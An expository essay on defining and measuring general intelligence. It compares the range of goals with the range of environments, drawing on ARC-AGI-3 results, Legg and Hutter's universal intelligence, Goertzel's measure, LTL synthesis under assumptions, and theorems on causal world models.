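ARC-AGI-3 is a set of turn-based puzzle games whose players receive neither the rules nor the goal. According to *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026), by ARC Prize, the organization behind the games, agents must explore, "infer goals" and build a model of the environment "without explicit instructions". The only hints are sparse rewards. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) adds that models aren't told how the test scores them and see only the current picture and the level they are on.

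| | Rules | Goal | Preparation for each game |
|---|---|---|---|
| General game playing | in writing | in writing | minutes |
| AlphaZero | in a simulator | built into training | hours to days of self-play |
| ARC-AGI-3 | withheld | withheld | none |

People can solve all the games in ARC-AGI-3. The first scores for leading models were close to zero, and ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* still reported 0.43% for GPT-5.5 and 0.18% for Opus 4.7. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 set a record of 30.16% in July 2026, according to ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026). In September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra reached 62.7% on the Standard harness. A harness is the software that connects a model to the game, and the Standard one lets the model carry forward only the notes it chooses to write.

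On a second harness, which keeps the model's hidden reasoning between moves and condenses long histories, the same model scored 99.9%. ARC Prize uses the Standard harness to compare models from different companies under equal conditions, and the second, called Provider Adapter, to see what a model can do with the memory features its developer designed for it. OpenAI had complained in July about the effect of the official harness on its previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol. With OpenAI's own setup, that model solved all six levels of a game in which no leading model had got past the first. OpenAI has an obvious interest in the higher figure, but ARC Prize's results for Astra confirm that memory makes a large difference, since an agent that has worked out a game's goal still has to remember it.

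The score also counts how many actions an agent needs. About 500 members of the public played the games, and the baseline for each level is the median number of actions among those who completed it. At the highest effort setting on the Provider Adapter harness, Astra used fewer actions than this baseline on 96% of levels. Brute-force exploration would waste many actions, so Astra must have inferred the rules and goals quickly.

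In a separate test, Astra could also write and run programs. It wrote new tools for each game, including search algorithms and planners. For a maze with guards, it began with a program for finding routes, then added one for combat and another for moving patrols, and checked the programs' predictions against what happened. An agent like this builds its own description of the environment and its own search process, and sets its own goal.

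ARC-AGI-3 tests a skill that the goal language of a search process doesn't describe. The user never states a goal, so an agent could score 100% without being able to accept one, and a planner that accepts every LTLf formula would have no input. The goals are also of a limited type. ARC Prize notes that the games have deterministic, closed-ended mechanics and goals, and it doesn't regard Astra's result as proof of general intelligence.

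## Intelligence measures that put the goal inside the environment

Like ARC-AGI-3, a well-known mathematical definition of machine intelligence leaves the agent to work out its goal from rewards. In *Universal Intelligence*, Legg and Hutter (2007) reviewed definitions by psychologists and AI researchers and condensed them into the statement that intelligence "measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". They then turned this statement into a formula that has no separate term for goals.

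### The formula

At each step, the environment sends an observation $o$ and a reward $r$ between 0 and 1, and the agent replies with an action $a$. This produces a history $o_1r_1a_1o_2r_2a_2\ldots$ An agent $\pi$ is any rule that picks the next action from the history so far, possibly at random. An environment $\mu$ is any rule that gives the probabilities of the next observation and reward from the history so far.

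In one of Legg and Hutter's examples, the environment tosses two 50-cent coins at each turn, and the agent guesses the number of heads and keeps the coins if it is right. With fair coins, the best agent always guesses one. A better general-purpose agent would keep track of the results and change its guess if the coins turned out to be biased.

To score an agent in one environment, Legg and Hutter add up its rewards. They decided against a fixed discount because it makes an agent ignore everything beyond a certain horizon, and for every horizon some task needs a longer one. Instead, they admit only environments that never pay more than 1 in total, so that

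$$V_\mu^\pi=\mathbb{E}\Bigl[\sum_{i=1}^{\infty}r_i\Bigr]\le 1.$$

There are infinitely many environments, so they can't all have equal weight. Legg and Hutter give simpler ones more weight, and define the *universal intelligence* of an agent as

$$\Upsilon(\pi)=\sum_{\mu\in E}2^{-K(\mu)}\,V_\mu^\pi.$$

- $E$ is the set of all environments whose probabilities a program can compute and whose total reward never exceeds 1.
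- $K(\mu)$ is the Kolmogorov complexity of $\mu$, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. The programs run on a fixed *reference machine*, a universal Turing machine, which can run any program.
- $2^{-K(\mu)}$ is the weight of $\mu$. Each extra bit of description halves it.
- $V_\mu^\pi$ is the expected total reward of agent $\pi$ in $\mu$.

The weights express Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. The sequence 2, 4, 6, 8 could continue with 10, but it also fits a polynomial whose next value is 58. The correct answer on an intelligence test is 10, and Legg and Hutter want their measure to favor agents that also choose the simpler pattern.

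The chess computer Deep Blue gets a very low score because it does nothing useful in any environment except chess. A crude learner scores higher by keeping a table of which action earned the most reward after each observation. It fails in an environment that rewards the agent only when its action differs from its previous one, so a learner with a longer memory scores even higher. AIXI, a theoretical agent that Hutter defined earlier, scores highest. It considers every environment that fits the history, weights each by its simplicity, and takes the action with the highest expected reward. No program can compute AIXI, or any agent's exact score, because no program can compute $K$.

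### One robot, two environments

Legg and Hutter give an agent its goal through a reward signal, which works like the treats in animal training. In a narrow sense the agent's goal is always to collect reward, but the environment's designer decides what earns it. They also considered two other methods. Building the goal in would limit each agent to one goal. Explaining the goal in words would require too much of the agent, since this hardly works even with a dog.

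For the robot in the four rooms, the office goal becomes an environment that gives a reward of 1 when the robot first enters the office. The errand becomes one that gives a reward of 1 when the robot first enters the office after visiting the store, provided it has stayed out of the kitchen. The rooms, the doors and everything the robot sees are the same in both, but Legg and Hutter count them as two environments, so changing the robot's goal also changes its environment.

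Rewards may depend on the whole history, so $E$ contains goals, such as the errand, that no Markov reward over the four rooms can express. Like discounted rewards, $E$ leaves out the staying task, because a tiny chance of leaving the hall lowers the expected reward only slightly.

The robot also has to discover by trial which of the two environments it is in. Legg and Hutter point out that tests with animals have the same difficulty, because it is hard to separate solving a task from finding out what the task is. An agent that could take a stated goal and act on it would get no credit for that ability. A planner such as LAMA couldn't take the test without a program around it that learned the environment, guessed the goal and wrote both down.

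Legg and Hutter concede part of this. They write that the physical universe contains no notion of reward, and that a human's pain on touching something hot arises inside the human. A "more accurate framework" would have an agent, an environment and a separate goal system that interprets the state of the environment and gives out rewards. They leave out the separate goal system because including it in the environment is enough for their purposes, but that choice does affect the weights on environments.

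### Twenty bits of goal

Suppose the shortest program for the building, with its rooms, doors and starting position, takes 100 bits. The office reward adds 10 bits, and the errand reward adds 30, because its rule has to keep track of the store and the kitchen.

| Environment | Shortest program | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| building with office goal | 110 bits | $2^{-110}\approx 7.7\times10^{-34}$ |
| building with errand | 130 bits | $2^{-130}\approx 7.3\times10^{-40}$ |

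The office goal counts $2^{20}$ (1,048,576) times as much as the errand. The 100 bits for the building cancel out, so the ratio depends only on the goals. If two robots do equally well in every other environment, but one always achieves the office goal and never the errand while the other does the reverse, the first has the higher universal intelligence. To match it, the second would need to achieve about a million more 30-bit goals that the first fails.

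The measure's goal language is the reference machine's programming language, which determines what reward rules are possible and how much each one counts, based on its length. Someone who mostly wants an agent to run errands would weight the rules differently.

Legg and Hutter could reply that the reward rule is one more thing the agent has to guess, and that a test of good guessing should favor simple rules. This defense is reasonable for agents that must infer their goals, but it doesn't apply when the user states the goal, because the agent then has no goal to guess. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) goes further. It endorses measuring intelligence by decisions across a wide range of environments but rejects the appeal to Occam's razor altogether.

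The weights also fall so fast that most environments hardly affect an agent's score. According to *Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019), almost all environments have a complexity above 100, yet the score depends almost entirely on the rest. On that estimate, neither version of the robot's building noticeably affects the score.

### Rigging the reference machine

Kolmogorov complexity depends on the reference machine, but only up to a constant. If one universal machine can simulate another with a 20-bit program, switching between them adds at most 20 bits to any description. But an environment's weight halves with each extra bit, so 20 bits can change it by a factor of about a million.

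A universal machine can be built to favor any single goal. For example, a second machine can read the one-digit program "1" as a description of the robot's building with the errand, and run any program that starts with "0" by passing the rest to the original reference machine. The second machine is still universal, and every other description gets only one digit longer. But the building with the errand has a complexity of 1 and so a weight of one half, more than all other environments together.

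Legg and Hutter knew that changing the machine can change the ranking of agents. They suggested allowing only simple machines, and expected that switching between two of these would make little difference for highly intelligent agents. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) examines what happens without this restriction, allowing any weights that are positive for every environment and add up to at most 1.

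Leike and Hutter's simplest case uses an environment where AIXI's own first action leads to a reward of 0 forever and any other first action leads to a reward of 1 forever. If they give that environment 99.9% of the weight and spread the rest over all environments as before, AIXI, which still plans with the old weights, scores at most 0.001, while any agent that starts differently scores at least 0.999. They prove in a similar way that for every computable policy, including "do nothing", some choice of weights brings its score as close to the maximum as one likes.

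They also show that bad weights can ruin AIXI's behavior. For any computable policy, such as shuttling between the hall and the kitchen, one can add an environment that behaves exactly like the weighted average of all environments while the agent follows the policy, but never gives any reward again once the agent deviates. As long as the agent shuttles, it sees no evidence against this environment, because the environment and the average predict the same observations. If the environment has enough weight, AIXI keeps shuttling unless it expects almost no reward from doing so. Such an AIXI can score close to the minimum on the ordinary measure.

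Dropping the weights doesn't solve the problem. Without them, an agent could be called better than another if it does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. Leike and Hutter prove that no agent is better than another in this sense. Wherever two agents first act differently, some environment rewards the first forever after and gives the second nothing, and another environment does the reverse. The scoring function that rewards the shuttling robot for whatever it does relies on the same freedom to attach reward to any behavior.

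The remaining defense is to find a natural reference machine. Leike and Hutter describe a 2010 attempt by Markus Müller, who assigned probabilities to universal machines simulating one another, with shorter translation programs being more probable. He looked for a stable long-run distribution over machines, but none exists. Another idea is to require short translation programs between the chosen machine and a reference machine, but then someone has to choose the reference machine. Leike and Hutter conclude that AIXI is a relative theory of intelligence and that the score is "entirely subjective".

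Nobody would propose one of the rigged machines for a real test, but a designer can introduce a bias without meaning to, as the errand example shows. If the designer's language happens to have a short command for rewarding arrival at a place, but none for rewarding arrival after something else has happened, the measure gives destinations more weight than errands.

### Goals that real numbers can't rank

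Alexander (2020), in *The Archimedean trap*, objects to the reward signal itself, because rewards are real numbers and some goals don't fit the structure of the real numbers. Real numbers have the Archimedean property, which means that repeatedly adding the same positive amount, however small, eventually exceeds any given number. Alexander imagines a robotic surgeon that could make an infinite series of mistakes, each significantly worse than the one before, with killing the patient significantly worse than all of them. If "significantly worse" means a reward lower by at least some fixed amount, the rewards for the mistakes eventually fall below the reward for killing the patient.

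A very large finite penalty or reward cannot always replace an infinite one, as Alexander illustrates with two buttons. The red button always gives a reward of 1. The blue button gives an infinite reward on every press whose number is a power of two (1st, 2nd, 4th, 8th and so on) and nothing otherwise. If the infinite reward is replaced with a million, the agent eventually switches to the wrong button. After press 1,048,576, the next blue reward is another 1,048,576 presses away, and the red button gives more than a million over that many presses. A designer could double the blue reward each time, but Alexander says that this merely hard-codes the right behavior, which is possible only because the environment is so simple.

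Another reply is that real tasks have finitely many outcomes. A robot that works in four rooms for one day has a finite number of trajectories, and real numbers can rank any finite set. Alexander gives mathematical examples that this reply doesn't cover. There is an infinite series of arithmetical theories, each proving the consistency of the previous one, and another theory stronger than all of them. Real-number rewards would not be enough for an agent whose task is to write the strongest theory it can, and he argues that an agent with human-level intelligence should at least understand such a task.

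His proof requires a fixed minimum difference. Without one, the mistakes could have penalties of 1/2, 3/4, 7/8 and so on, with a penalty of 1 for killing the patient. Death would still rank as the worst outcome, but the later mistakes would be almost as bad, so the surgeon would accept the patient's nearly certain death for a small chance of avoiding one of them. Legg and Hutter's cap on total reward has a similar effect. If differences of less than 0.01 are too small to count, at most 101 levels fit from 0 to 1, the same number as in a GDL payoff.

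For most practical goals, 101 levels are probably enough. The argument matters more for the claim that $\Upsilon$ covers every goal, because a short program can describe the blue button's infinite rewards but $E$ contains no environment that gives them. Alexander adds that if intelligence itself has a non-Archimedean structure, no real-valued measure of it can be accurate. He offers this as the concrete objection that Legg and Hutter said their critics had never given.

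### From the definition to a test

Legg and Hutter present $\Upsilon$ as a definition rather than a test, but they outline how a test could work. Testers would generate environment programs at random, run the agent in each, and weight the results by program length. They could replace $K$ with Levin's complexity measure, which is computable and also takes running time into account.

José Hernández-Orallo had already used Levin's measure in his *C-Test*, which asks people or programs to continue sequences. The sequence "a, d, g, j" (followed by m) has a complexity of 9, and "a, a, z, c, y, e, x" (followed by g) has a complexity of 12. Subjects know the goal but not the pattern. Legg and Hutter criticize the test because subjects only watch a sequence and never act on an environment.

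*Measuring universal intelligence* (Hernández-Orallo and Dowe, 2010) proposes an interactive version, the *anytime intelligence test*. It adjusts the difficulty to the agent's performance, and the tester can stop it at any moment and still get a score, which becomes more reliable the longer the test runs. *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (Legg and Veness, 2011) gives a practical approximation. Both make the measure usable, but the goal is still part of each environment, and the tester's choice of a concrete language for writing environments also determines which goals have short descriptions.

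### Separate weights for goals

The AI researcher Ben Goertzel keeps goals and environments apart. Goertzel (2009), in *Toward a General Theory of General Intelligence*, wanted a definition that was neither excessively general in the mathematical sense nor excessively modeled on humans. His *Toward a Formal Characterization of Real-World General Intelligence* (2010) defines *pragmatic general intelligence* as the ability to achieve goals in environments, relative to one probability distribution over environments and another over goals. Leaving out how long the agent has for each goal, the formula is

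$$\Pi(\pi)=\sum_{\mu}\sum_{g}\nu(\mu)\,\gamma(g,\mu)\,V_{\mu,g}^{\pi}.$$

Here $\nu(\mu)$ is the weight of environment $\mu$, $\gamma(g,\mu)$ is the weight of goal $g$ in that environment, and $V_{\mu,g}^\pi$ is how well the agent achieves $g$ there. The goal weights may depend on the environment because some goals make no sense in some environments, such as tidying an office where there is no office. If $\nu(\mu)=2^{-K(\mu)}$ and the only goal is "collect the reward", the formula reduces to Legg and Hutter's.

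The next table shows the two robots from the 20-bit example. Each entry is the robot's score in the building as a share of the highest possible score for these two goals.

| Weights of the two goals | Robot that achieves only the office goal | Robot that achieves only the errand |
|---|---|---|
| by program length (Legg and Hutter) | 99.9999% | 0.0001% |
| equal | 50% | 50% |
| 10% office goal, 90% errand | 10% | 90% |

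With Goertzel's formula, the owner can choose the third row without changing the description of the building. If the owner later wants different things, $\gamma$ changes and $\nu$ stays the same.

A drawback of Goertzel's measure is that it gives no single score, so two people with different distributions can rank the same two agents in opposite orders. Legg and Hutter wanted one absolute number for every machine, but their number also depends on a choice of programming language, which is harder to notice. Goertzel's distributions are easier to debate, since people can discuss how often someone wants an errand run, but few have an opinion about which universal Turing machine to use.

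An average also doesn't separate how well an agent performs from how wide a range of goals it can achieve. An agent that always achieves half of the goals, by weight, and never the others gets the same score as one that achieves every goal half the time. Goertzel therefore adds a separate measure of generality, meant to distinguish general from narrow AI. He also proposes a version of the formula that accounts for the computing resources the agent uses. Legg and Hutter reject including resource use in a definition of intelligence. They argue that if a rat could learn and solve problems as well as a human, nobody would call the rat more intelligent just because its brain is smaller.

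### Writing the environment into the goal

In Legg and Hutter's measure, every agent has the same goal and everything else is part of the environment. Reactive synthesis can do the reverse. The solver works in a single environment where anything can happen next, and the user writes all facts about the real environment into the formula.

Aminof, De Giacomo and colleagues (2018) study this construction in *Planning and Synthesis Under Assumptions*. If the office door may stick, for example, the user writes an *assumption* $\omega$ by joining three kinds of formula with "and".

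1. The starting state, *hall*.
2. The rules of movement, such as $\mathsf{G}\bigl(\mathit{hall}\wedge\mathit{try\text{-}office}\rightarrow\mathsf{X}(\mathit{hall}\vee\mathit{office})\bigr)$, which means that a robot that tries the office door from the hall is in the hall or the office at the next step.
3. Fairness, $\mathsf{GF}(\mathit{hall}\wedge\mathit{try\text{-}office})\rightarrow\mathsf{GF}(\mathit{hall}\wedge\mathit{try\text{-}office}\wedge\mathsf{X}\,\mathit{office})$, which means that if the robot keeps trying, the door keeps opening from time to time.

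The goal $\gamma$ is the robot's errand, and $\omega$ is the set of rules its surroundings are assumed to follow. The solver looks for a policy that makes $\omega\rightarrow\gamma$ true whatever happens. The formula is true whenever the surroundings break a rule, so the robot only has to complete the errand in worlds that obey them all.

Aminof and colleagues show that the first two parts grow only in proportion to the size of the planning domain's description. Fairness takes much more space because it needs a clause for every combination of state and action.

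Adding assumptions about the environment does not change the worst-case complexity of planning for LTL goals, if the assumptions are counted as part of the goal. The planning algorithm keeps the time exponential in the size of the domain by turning the domain directly into an automaton instead of including it in the formula. If the domain were in the formula, the usual translation of LTL could add a second exponential. For a domain with 20 yes-or-no facts, the number of states could then have over 300,000 digits. These are worst cases, but they are a reason not to include a large environment in the goal given to a general-purpose LTL solver.

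Assumptions about the environment can also make a simple goal harder. The errand is a goal about finite trajectories, but Zhu points out that the assumptions still need infinite ones, because the robot may need an unlimited number of steps. Fairness, for example, doesn't constrain the first hundred tries of the door. The user can reduce the whole problem to LTL synthesis, but then can't use the faster tools for LTLf.

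### Winning by breaking the assumption

An implication is also true when its first half is false. The GR(1) goal "if the office door opens again and again, the robot visits the office and the store again and again" is an implication, so a robot that can lean against the door can satisfy it by holding the door shut forever.

Aminof and colleagues therefore accept $\omega$ as an assumption only if the environment can make it true whatever the agent does. For example, "the door opens again and again" qualifies if the robot can't touch the door, but not if the robot can block it. They reject a formula requiring the agent to eventually perform a certain action, since the agent may decide not to. *Planning under LTL Environment Specifications* (Aminof, De Giacomo and colleagues, 2019) characterizes exactly which LTL formulas qualify.

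The rules of a planning domain can fail the same test if the user writes them carelessly. Suppose the assumption includes the rule that the robot only takes actions whose preconditions hold. If the robot tries to enter the office from the kitchen, which has no door to the office, it makes the assumption false and so satisfies the formula without running the errand. Aminof and colleagues avoid this by making the rules of movement apply only until the robot's first impossible action. After that, the environment may do anything and the assumption still counts as true, so the robot still has to run the errand and can no longer rely on the doors.

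They also require the assumption to be compatible with the domain. If no environment could satisfy both, every policy would count as a solution to every goal, because there would be no environment in which the robot could fail.

Even with a legitimate assumption, the implication isn't quite equivalent to "achieve the goal in every environment that guarantees the assumption". Suppose the environment first decides whether to ring a bell, and the robot then decides whether to light its lamp. The assumption is "if the bell rings, the lamp is lit", and the goal is "if the bell rings, the lamp is unlit". Since the robot controls the lamp, the environment can guarantee the assumption only by not ringing the bell, and then every policy achieves the goal. But a robot that always lights its lamp violates the implication if the bell does ring, because the assumption is then true and the goal false.

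Aminof and colleagues prove that the difference never affects whether a solution exists. A policy that satisfies the implication achieves the goal in every environment that guarantees the assumption. Conversely, if no policy satisfies the implication, the environment has a strategy that makes the assumption true and the goal false against every policy, because one side always has a winning strategy in these games. That strategy guarantees the assumption, so no policy achieves the goal in every environment that guarantees it. A user can therefore solve the implication with an ordinary solver, as long as the assumption is legitimate. Checking legitimacy takes doubly exponential time in the worst case, as does solving the problem itself.

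The check rules out assumptions that the robot could break, but not assumptions that are false. For example, fairness still passes the check as an assumption about a sticking office door when somebody has welded the door shut, and the robot will keep trying the door until its battery runs out.

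## Range of goals against range of environments

The robot that keeps trying a welded door has a clear goal but a false description of its environment. Another robot might know its building perfectly but have no way to accept the errand as a goal. A general search process needs to handle a wide range of both goals and environments, but anyone who wants a single test of generality has to decide which range counts for more.

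For example, a person who keeps one hand on the wall while walking will get out of any maze whose walls all connect. This rule works in infinitely many environments but for only one goal, getting out. The lookup table for the four rooms covers every destination, but only in one building.

Recent work distinguishes the range of goals from the range of environments. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) defines a generalist agent as one that can perform diverse tasks across environments, and uses separate symbols for environment and task. In *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?*, Yamin, Deka and colleagues (2026) describe two axes, goal generality and domain robustness.

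### The case for goals

A fixed rule can work in many environments without searching. The maze rule succeeds in mazes that nobody has walked before, but it has no input for a goal. If the maze's owner wants visitors to leave without passing the fountain, the rule can't take that into account. A planner that accepts "never" goals can take "never pass the fountain" as input and return a different route. Success in a wide range of environments is therefore weak evidence of search, whereas changing the plan when the goal changes is fairly strong evidence.

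Goals are also easier than environments to vary on their own. A tester can change the goal and keep the map, the starting room and the time limit the same. Moving to another building changes the number of rooms, the length of the plans and which goals make sense, so a lower score there is harder to explain.

*On the Measure of Intelligence* (Chollet, 2019) reports that people quickly find a round trip through a small set of cities that is close to the shortest one. When asked for the longest round trip through the same cities, they do worse than a trivial method that always travels to the farthest remaining city. This counts against the view that heuristics belong to the environment and carry over to any goal, and it suggests that success on many maps is weak evidence of success at new goals on those maps.

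### The case for environments

Chollet instead uses the example to show that human intelligence is specialized. His main argument is that a system's score on a known task doesn't show how it would cope with something new, because a developer can build in the answers or supply unlimited training data. He imagines a table that stores responses to situations and, in a new situation, uses the response stored for the most similar one. With enough data, such a table can master any video game.

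When a search process is tested in only one environment, the developer can build the floor plan into it, so it can do well without being general, even if the goal language is rich. Chollet gives OpenAI's program for the video game Dota 2 as an example of a strong but narrow system. It beat top players after 45,000 years of simulated play, but it could play only 16 of the game's more than 100 characters, and within days ordinary players found reliable ways to beat it.

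Chollet contrasts such systems with a household robot that can walk into a random kitchen and make a cup of coffee. This test has one goal and a very wide range of environments, and he counts passing it as "broad generalization". The kitchen has to be new to the robot's developers as well as to the robot. If they have written its floor plan into the program, the robot's success is due to their foresight rather than its own flexibility.

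Planners are another argument for this side. Because they accept new environments, a translator can give them temporal goals, which it can't do for a controller tied to one floor plan. A process that handles a range of environments can therefore also handle some range of goals, at least if it reads descriptions of those environments.

Chollet's definitions don't favor environments over goals, though. His "task" combines a generator of situations with a function that scores the responses. Playing chess to have the most pawns left is a new task by this definition, and so is playing on a different board. He asks for novelty, which a new goal can also provide.

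### Learning speed as a third answer

Chollet treats skill as the product of intelligence, which he defines as how efficiently a system acquires skills over a range of tasks, given its prior knowledge, its practice and the difficulty of generalizing. By this definition, if two systems start with similar knowledge and get the same practice on unfamiliar tasks, the one that ends up more skilled is more intelligent.

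*ARC-AGI-3* (2026) measures this by counting the actions an agent needs to solve an environment on first contact. Data, time, computation and risk could also count as resources, and the paper acknowledges that counting only actions is an opinionated choice. This choice can hide large differences. In earlier ARC tests, according to *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026), systems with similar accuracy differed in efficiency by a factor of more than a thousand.

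The range of environments a system can handle is a good measure of generality for agents that have to find things out, but a poor one for planners. Chollet says that a system without uncertainty doesn't generalize at all, and gives the example of a sorting program with a proof that it always works. Breadth-first search is likewise proven to find a shortest plan for any floor plan it is given, so by his standard it doesn't generalize, although it accepts any finite environment.

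Two objections concern the definition itself. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) warns that the definition, as the ARC benchmarks apply it, may end up measuring aptitude at one class of puzzle. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), written as a dialogue, accepts that learning new skills efficiently is a sign of intelligence but doubts that intelligence consists only of that.

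Efficiency also has to be measured over some range of tasks. Chollet calls the value of one range over another "entirely subjective" and chooses the tasks that matter to humans. Anyone who adopts his definition still has to decide how many of those tasks should differ in their goals and how many in their environments.

### If each can be rewritten as the other

A third position is that the question is empty because there might be only one dimension, the range of problems. A translator can encode an errand as extra states in the environment, and a user of reactive synthesis can write the building into the goal as an assumption. Both rewritings preserve solutions. The objections to this position concern the size of the rewritten problem and what the solver knows when it starts.

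If any two of ten rooms may have a door between them, there are 45 possible doors and so $2^{45}$, or about 35 trillion, floor plans. A planning domain can cover all of them with 45 extra facts, one for each possible door, and a precondition that a door must exist to move between two rooms. A lookup table needs 100 entries for one floor plan, one for each combination of room and destination, and about 3.5 quadrillion for all of them. Combining many buildings into one environment is therefore easy for a process that reads descriptions but impractical for one that stores answers.

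Building goals into environments can take a lot of computation even for a planner, because some LTLf goals need huge automata. A problem can therefore be too large to solve even when a smaller, solvable problem has the same solutions.

The other difference is how much information the robot has. Suppose the hall has eight doors, and the robot has to enter the room that contains a red parcel. If the owner names the room, the robot needs one move. If not, it has to search. Finding the parcel on the $k$-th try takes $2k-1$ moves, because the robot has to return to the hall after each failed try, so the average is eight moves.

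Now suppose the right room changes from the third to the fifth, either because the owner changed the goal or because somebody moved the parcel. The successful trajectories are the same, so a formal problem that lists only those trajectories can't distinguish the two cases. But the robot still needs one move if it hears about the change and eight on average if it doesn't. The rewriting removes the line between goal and environment, and with it any record of what the agent knew beforehand, what the user supplied and what the agent had to discover.

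### What it takes to cope with a changed environment

One formal comparison of the two ranges concerns what each requires an agent to know. In *Robust agents learn causal world models*, Richens and Everitt (2024) study agents that keep making good decisions when their environment changes. They describe the environment with a *causal model*, a network of variables with arrows from causes to effects and a probability distribution for each variable given its direct causes. A change is an intervention that sets a variable to a fixed value or alters it by a fixed rule, regardless of its causes. The agent must also handle random mixtures of these changes.

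Suppose the robot's building has one lamp in the store and one in the office. At every step, the store lamp is on or off with equal probability, and the office lamp copies it 90% of the time.

| Store lamp | Office lamp | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| on | on | 0.45 |
| on | off | 0.05 |
| off | on | 0.05 |
| off | off | 0.45 |

The table would be the same if the office lamp were the random one and the store lamp copied it. Suppose a technician reports that the store lamp is stuck on. If the store lamp influences the office lamp, the office is lit 90% of the time, and otherwise only 50%. The robot has to decide whether to take a flashlight into the office. Going without one works only if the office is lit, and taking one works 70% of the time because its battery is unreliable. The robot should go without it in the first case and take it in the second, so it can't choose well unless it knows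 which lamp influences which.

Richens and Everitt prove that this holds quite generally. Given the best decisions under all mixtures of interventions, one can recover the causal arrows and probabilities for every variable that directly or indirectly affects success. *An Illustrated Summary of “Robust Agents Learn Causal World Model”* gives the intuition that an agent that keeps control of the outcome has to know what affects it directly, then what affects those variables, and so on upstream.

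The proof uses the mixture at which the agent's choice changes. Suppose the robot is told that the store lamp is stuck on with probability $q$, and that otherwise the office lamp is stuck off. If the office lamp copies the store lamp, going without the flashlight works with probability $0.9q$, which exceeds 0.7 once $q$ is above about 0.78. An observer who sees the robot switch at that value can divide 0.7 by 0.78 and recover the 90%. With the opposite arrow, the probability is $0.5q$, which is always below 0.7, so the robot never switches.

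Imperfect agents reveal only an approximate version of the model. If the robot may fall short of the best success rate by up to 0.05, it can switch anywhere between 0.72 and 0.83, so the estimate lies between 0.84 and 0.97. Richens and Everitt show that the error grows in proportion to the shortfall when the shortfall is small. They also prove the converse, that an agent with an accurate causal model has enough information to choose well for any goal about the modeled variables and after any such change.

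### Strictly more knowledge?

Richens and colleagues compare this theorem with their own result that success at many multi-step goals requires a model of the transition probabilities. They conclude that handling new environments takes strictly more knowledge than pursuing new goals. In their example, two variables, $X$ and $Y$, are in the same state, and $X$ influences $Y$. The transition probabilities are enough to plan for every goal, but almost any set of them is consistent with influence in either direction. Likewise, a robot that never meets a stuck lamp can pursue every goal about the two lamps equally well without knowing which one influences the other.

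The conclusion also requires that robustness to changes in the environment provide everything new goals require. Richens and Everitt show that the best decisions for one goal under all such changes determine the best decisions for other goals. The combined argument suggests that a range of environments is a more demanding test than a range of goals, but it depends on several assumptions.

- *The two variables change within the same step.* If the office lamp copied the store lamp one step later, the transition probabilities would reveal the direction. Richens and colleagues acknowledge that these probabilities contain some causal information and leave it open how much many-goal agents need.
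- *The goals concern the same part of the world.* The 2024 theorem recovers only variables that affect success. The flashlight robot can handle every lamp failure and know nothing about a bell in the kitchen, so a goal about the bell is beyond it.
- *The variables stay the same.* Richens and Everitt note that adding variables to an environment isn't naturally an intervention. A stuck lamp fits their definition, but a building with an extra wing doesn't.
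- *The agent's decisions don't change the world that determines success.* Taking a flashlight leaves the lamps alone, but walking through a door changes the state. The 2025 theorem is about agents that do change the state, so the argument combines results from two settings. Richens and Everitt expected their proof to extend, and Yamin and colleagues credit Ceriscioli and Mohan with an extension to such sequential decisions in 2025.

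The comparison also concerns only knowledge that the agent itself has. When a planner gets a new environment, the user writes the description, including the causal arrows, so the planner needs no causal knowledge in advance. LAMA, for example, needs no learning for either a new building or a new goal.

Yamin and colleagues study the opposite case, in which nobody tells the agent that its environment has changed. Suppose two buildings have identical halls, but the office is behind the left door in one and the right door in the other. A sign at the entrance names the building, and the robot reaches the hall two steps later. They prove that a robot that does well in both buildings must have different memories in the two halls. If the robot loses 0.5 by choosing the wrong door, the discount factor is 0.9 and its value is at most 0.04 below the best possible, then somebody could identify the building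 from its memory in the hall alone at least 90% of the time.

The robot can separate the two buildings by remembering a single word, "left" or "right", so separating them doesn't give it a model of either one. The second theorem adds a range of simple goals about what happens next. If the agent's memory is good enough to predict how well it could do on those goals, one can reconstruct the local transition probabilities from that memory. In this setting, varying the goals tests how much the agent knows about each environment, whereas varying the building tests only whether it can tell environments apart.

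*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the 2025 theorem to partially observed environments and to agents that choose at random. For a perfect agent, a transition with probability 0.5 and a goal depth of 201, the error bound for agents that may randomize is 0.07, compared with 0.05 in the original theorem. The new proof also uses far fewer goals than the original, because each goal has to join only two sequences of sub-goals.

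### Four systems side by side

Existing systems combine the two ranges in different ways. Three of the four in the next table appeared earlier: the planner LAMA with the Plan4Past translator, the LTL-following agent DeepLTL and the game player CadiaPlayer. The fourth is SIMA 2, a Google DeepMind agent presented in *SIMA 2* (Bolton, Lerchner and colleagues, 2025) as a generalist for virtual worlds. It follows instructions in ordinary language in 3D video games, using the screen as input and a keyboard and mouse to act.

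| System | Goals it accepts | Environments it accepts | Where its model comes from | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LAMA with Plan4Past | final states and pure-past LTL | any written planning domain with certain outcomes and features it supports | the user writes it | a new search for every problem, which may not finish |
| DeepLTL | LTL formulas about facts it has detectors for | the kind it trained in | it learns what it needs by practice | long training once, then little per goal |
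| CadiaPlayer | payoffs from 0 to 100 for final states | finite games with written rules and no hidden information | the rules of the game | minutes of preparation, then a search before every move |
| SIMA 2 | instructions in ordinary language | 3D worlds it can see on a screen | earlier training and what it observes | training a large model, then running it at every step |

No system in the table handles every goal and environment that another handles. DeepLTL accepts "visit the office again and again", which LAMA's goals can't express, but LAMA can take a written floor plan, which DeepLTL can't take as input. CadiaPlayer can handle opponents, while DeepLTL and LAMA, the other two systems with formal goals, don't plan against them. SIMA 2 can respond to "tidy the office", though that instruction, like any English goal, doesn't settle exactly what counts as success.

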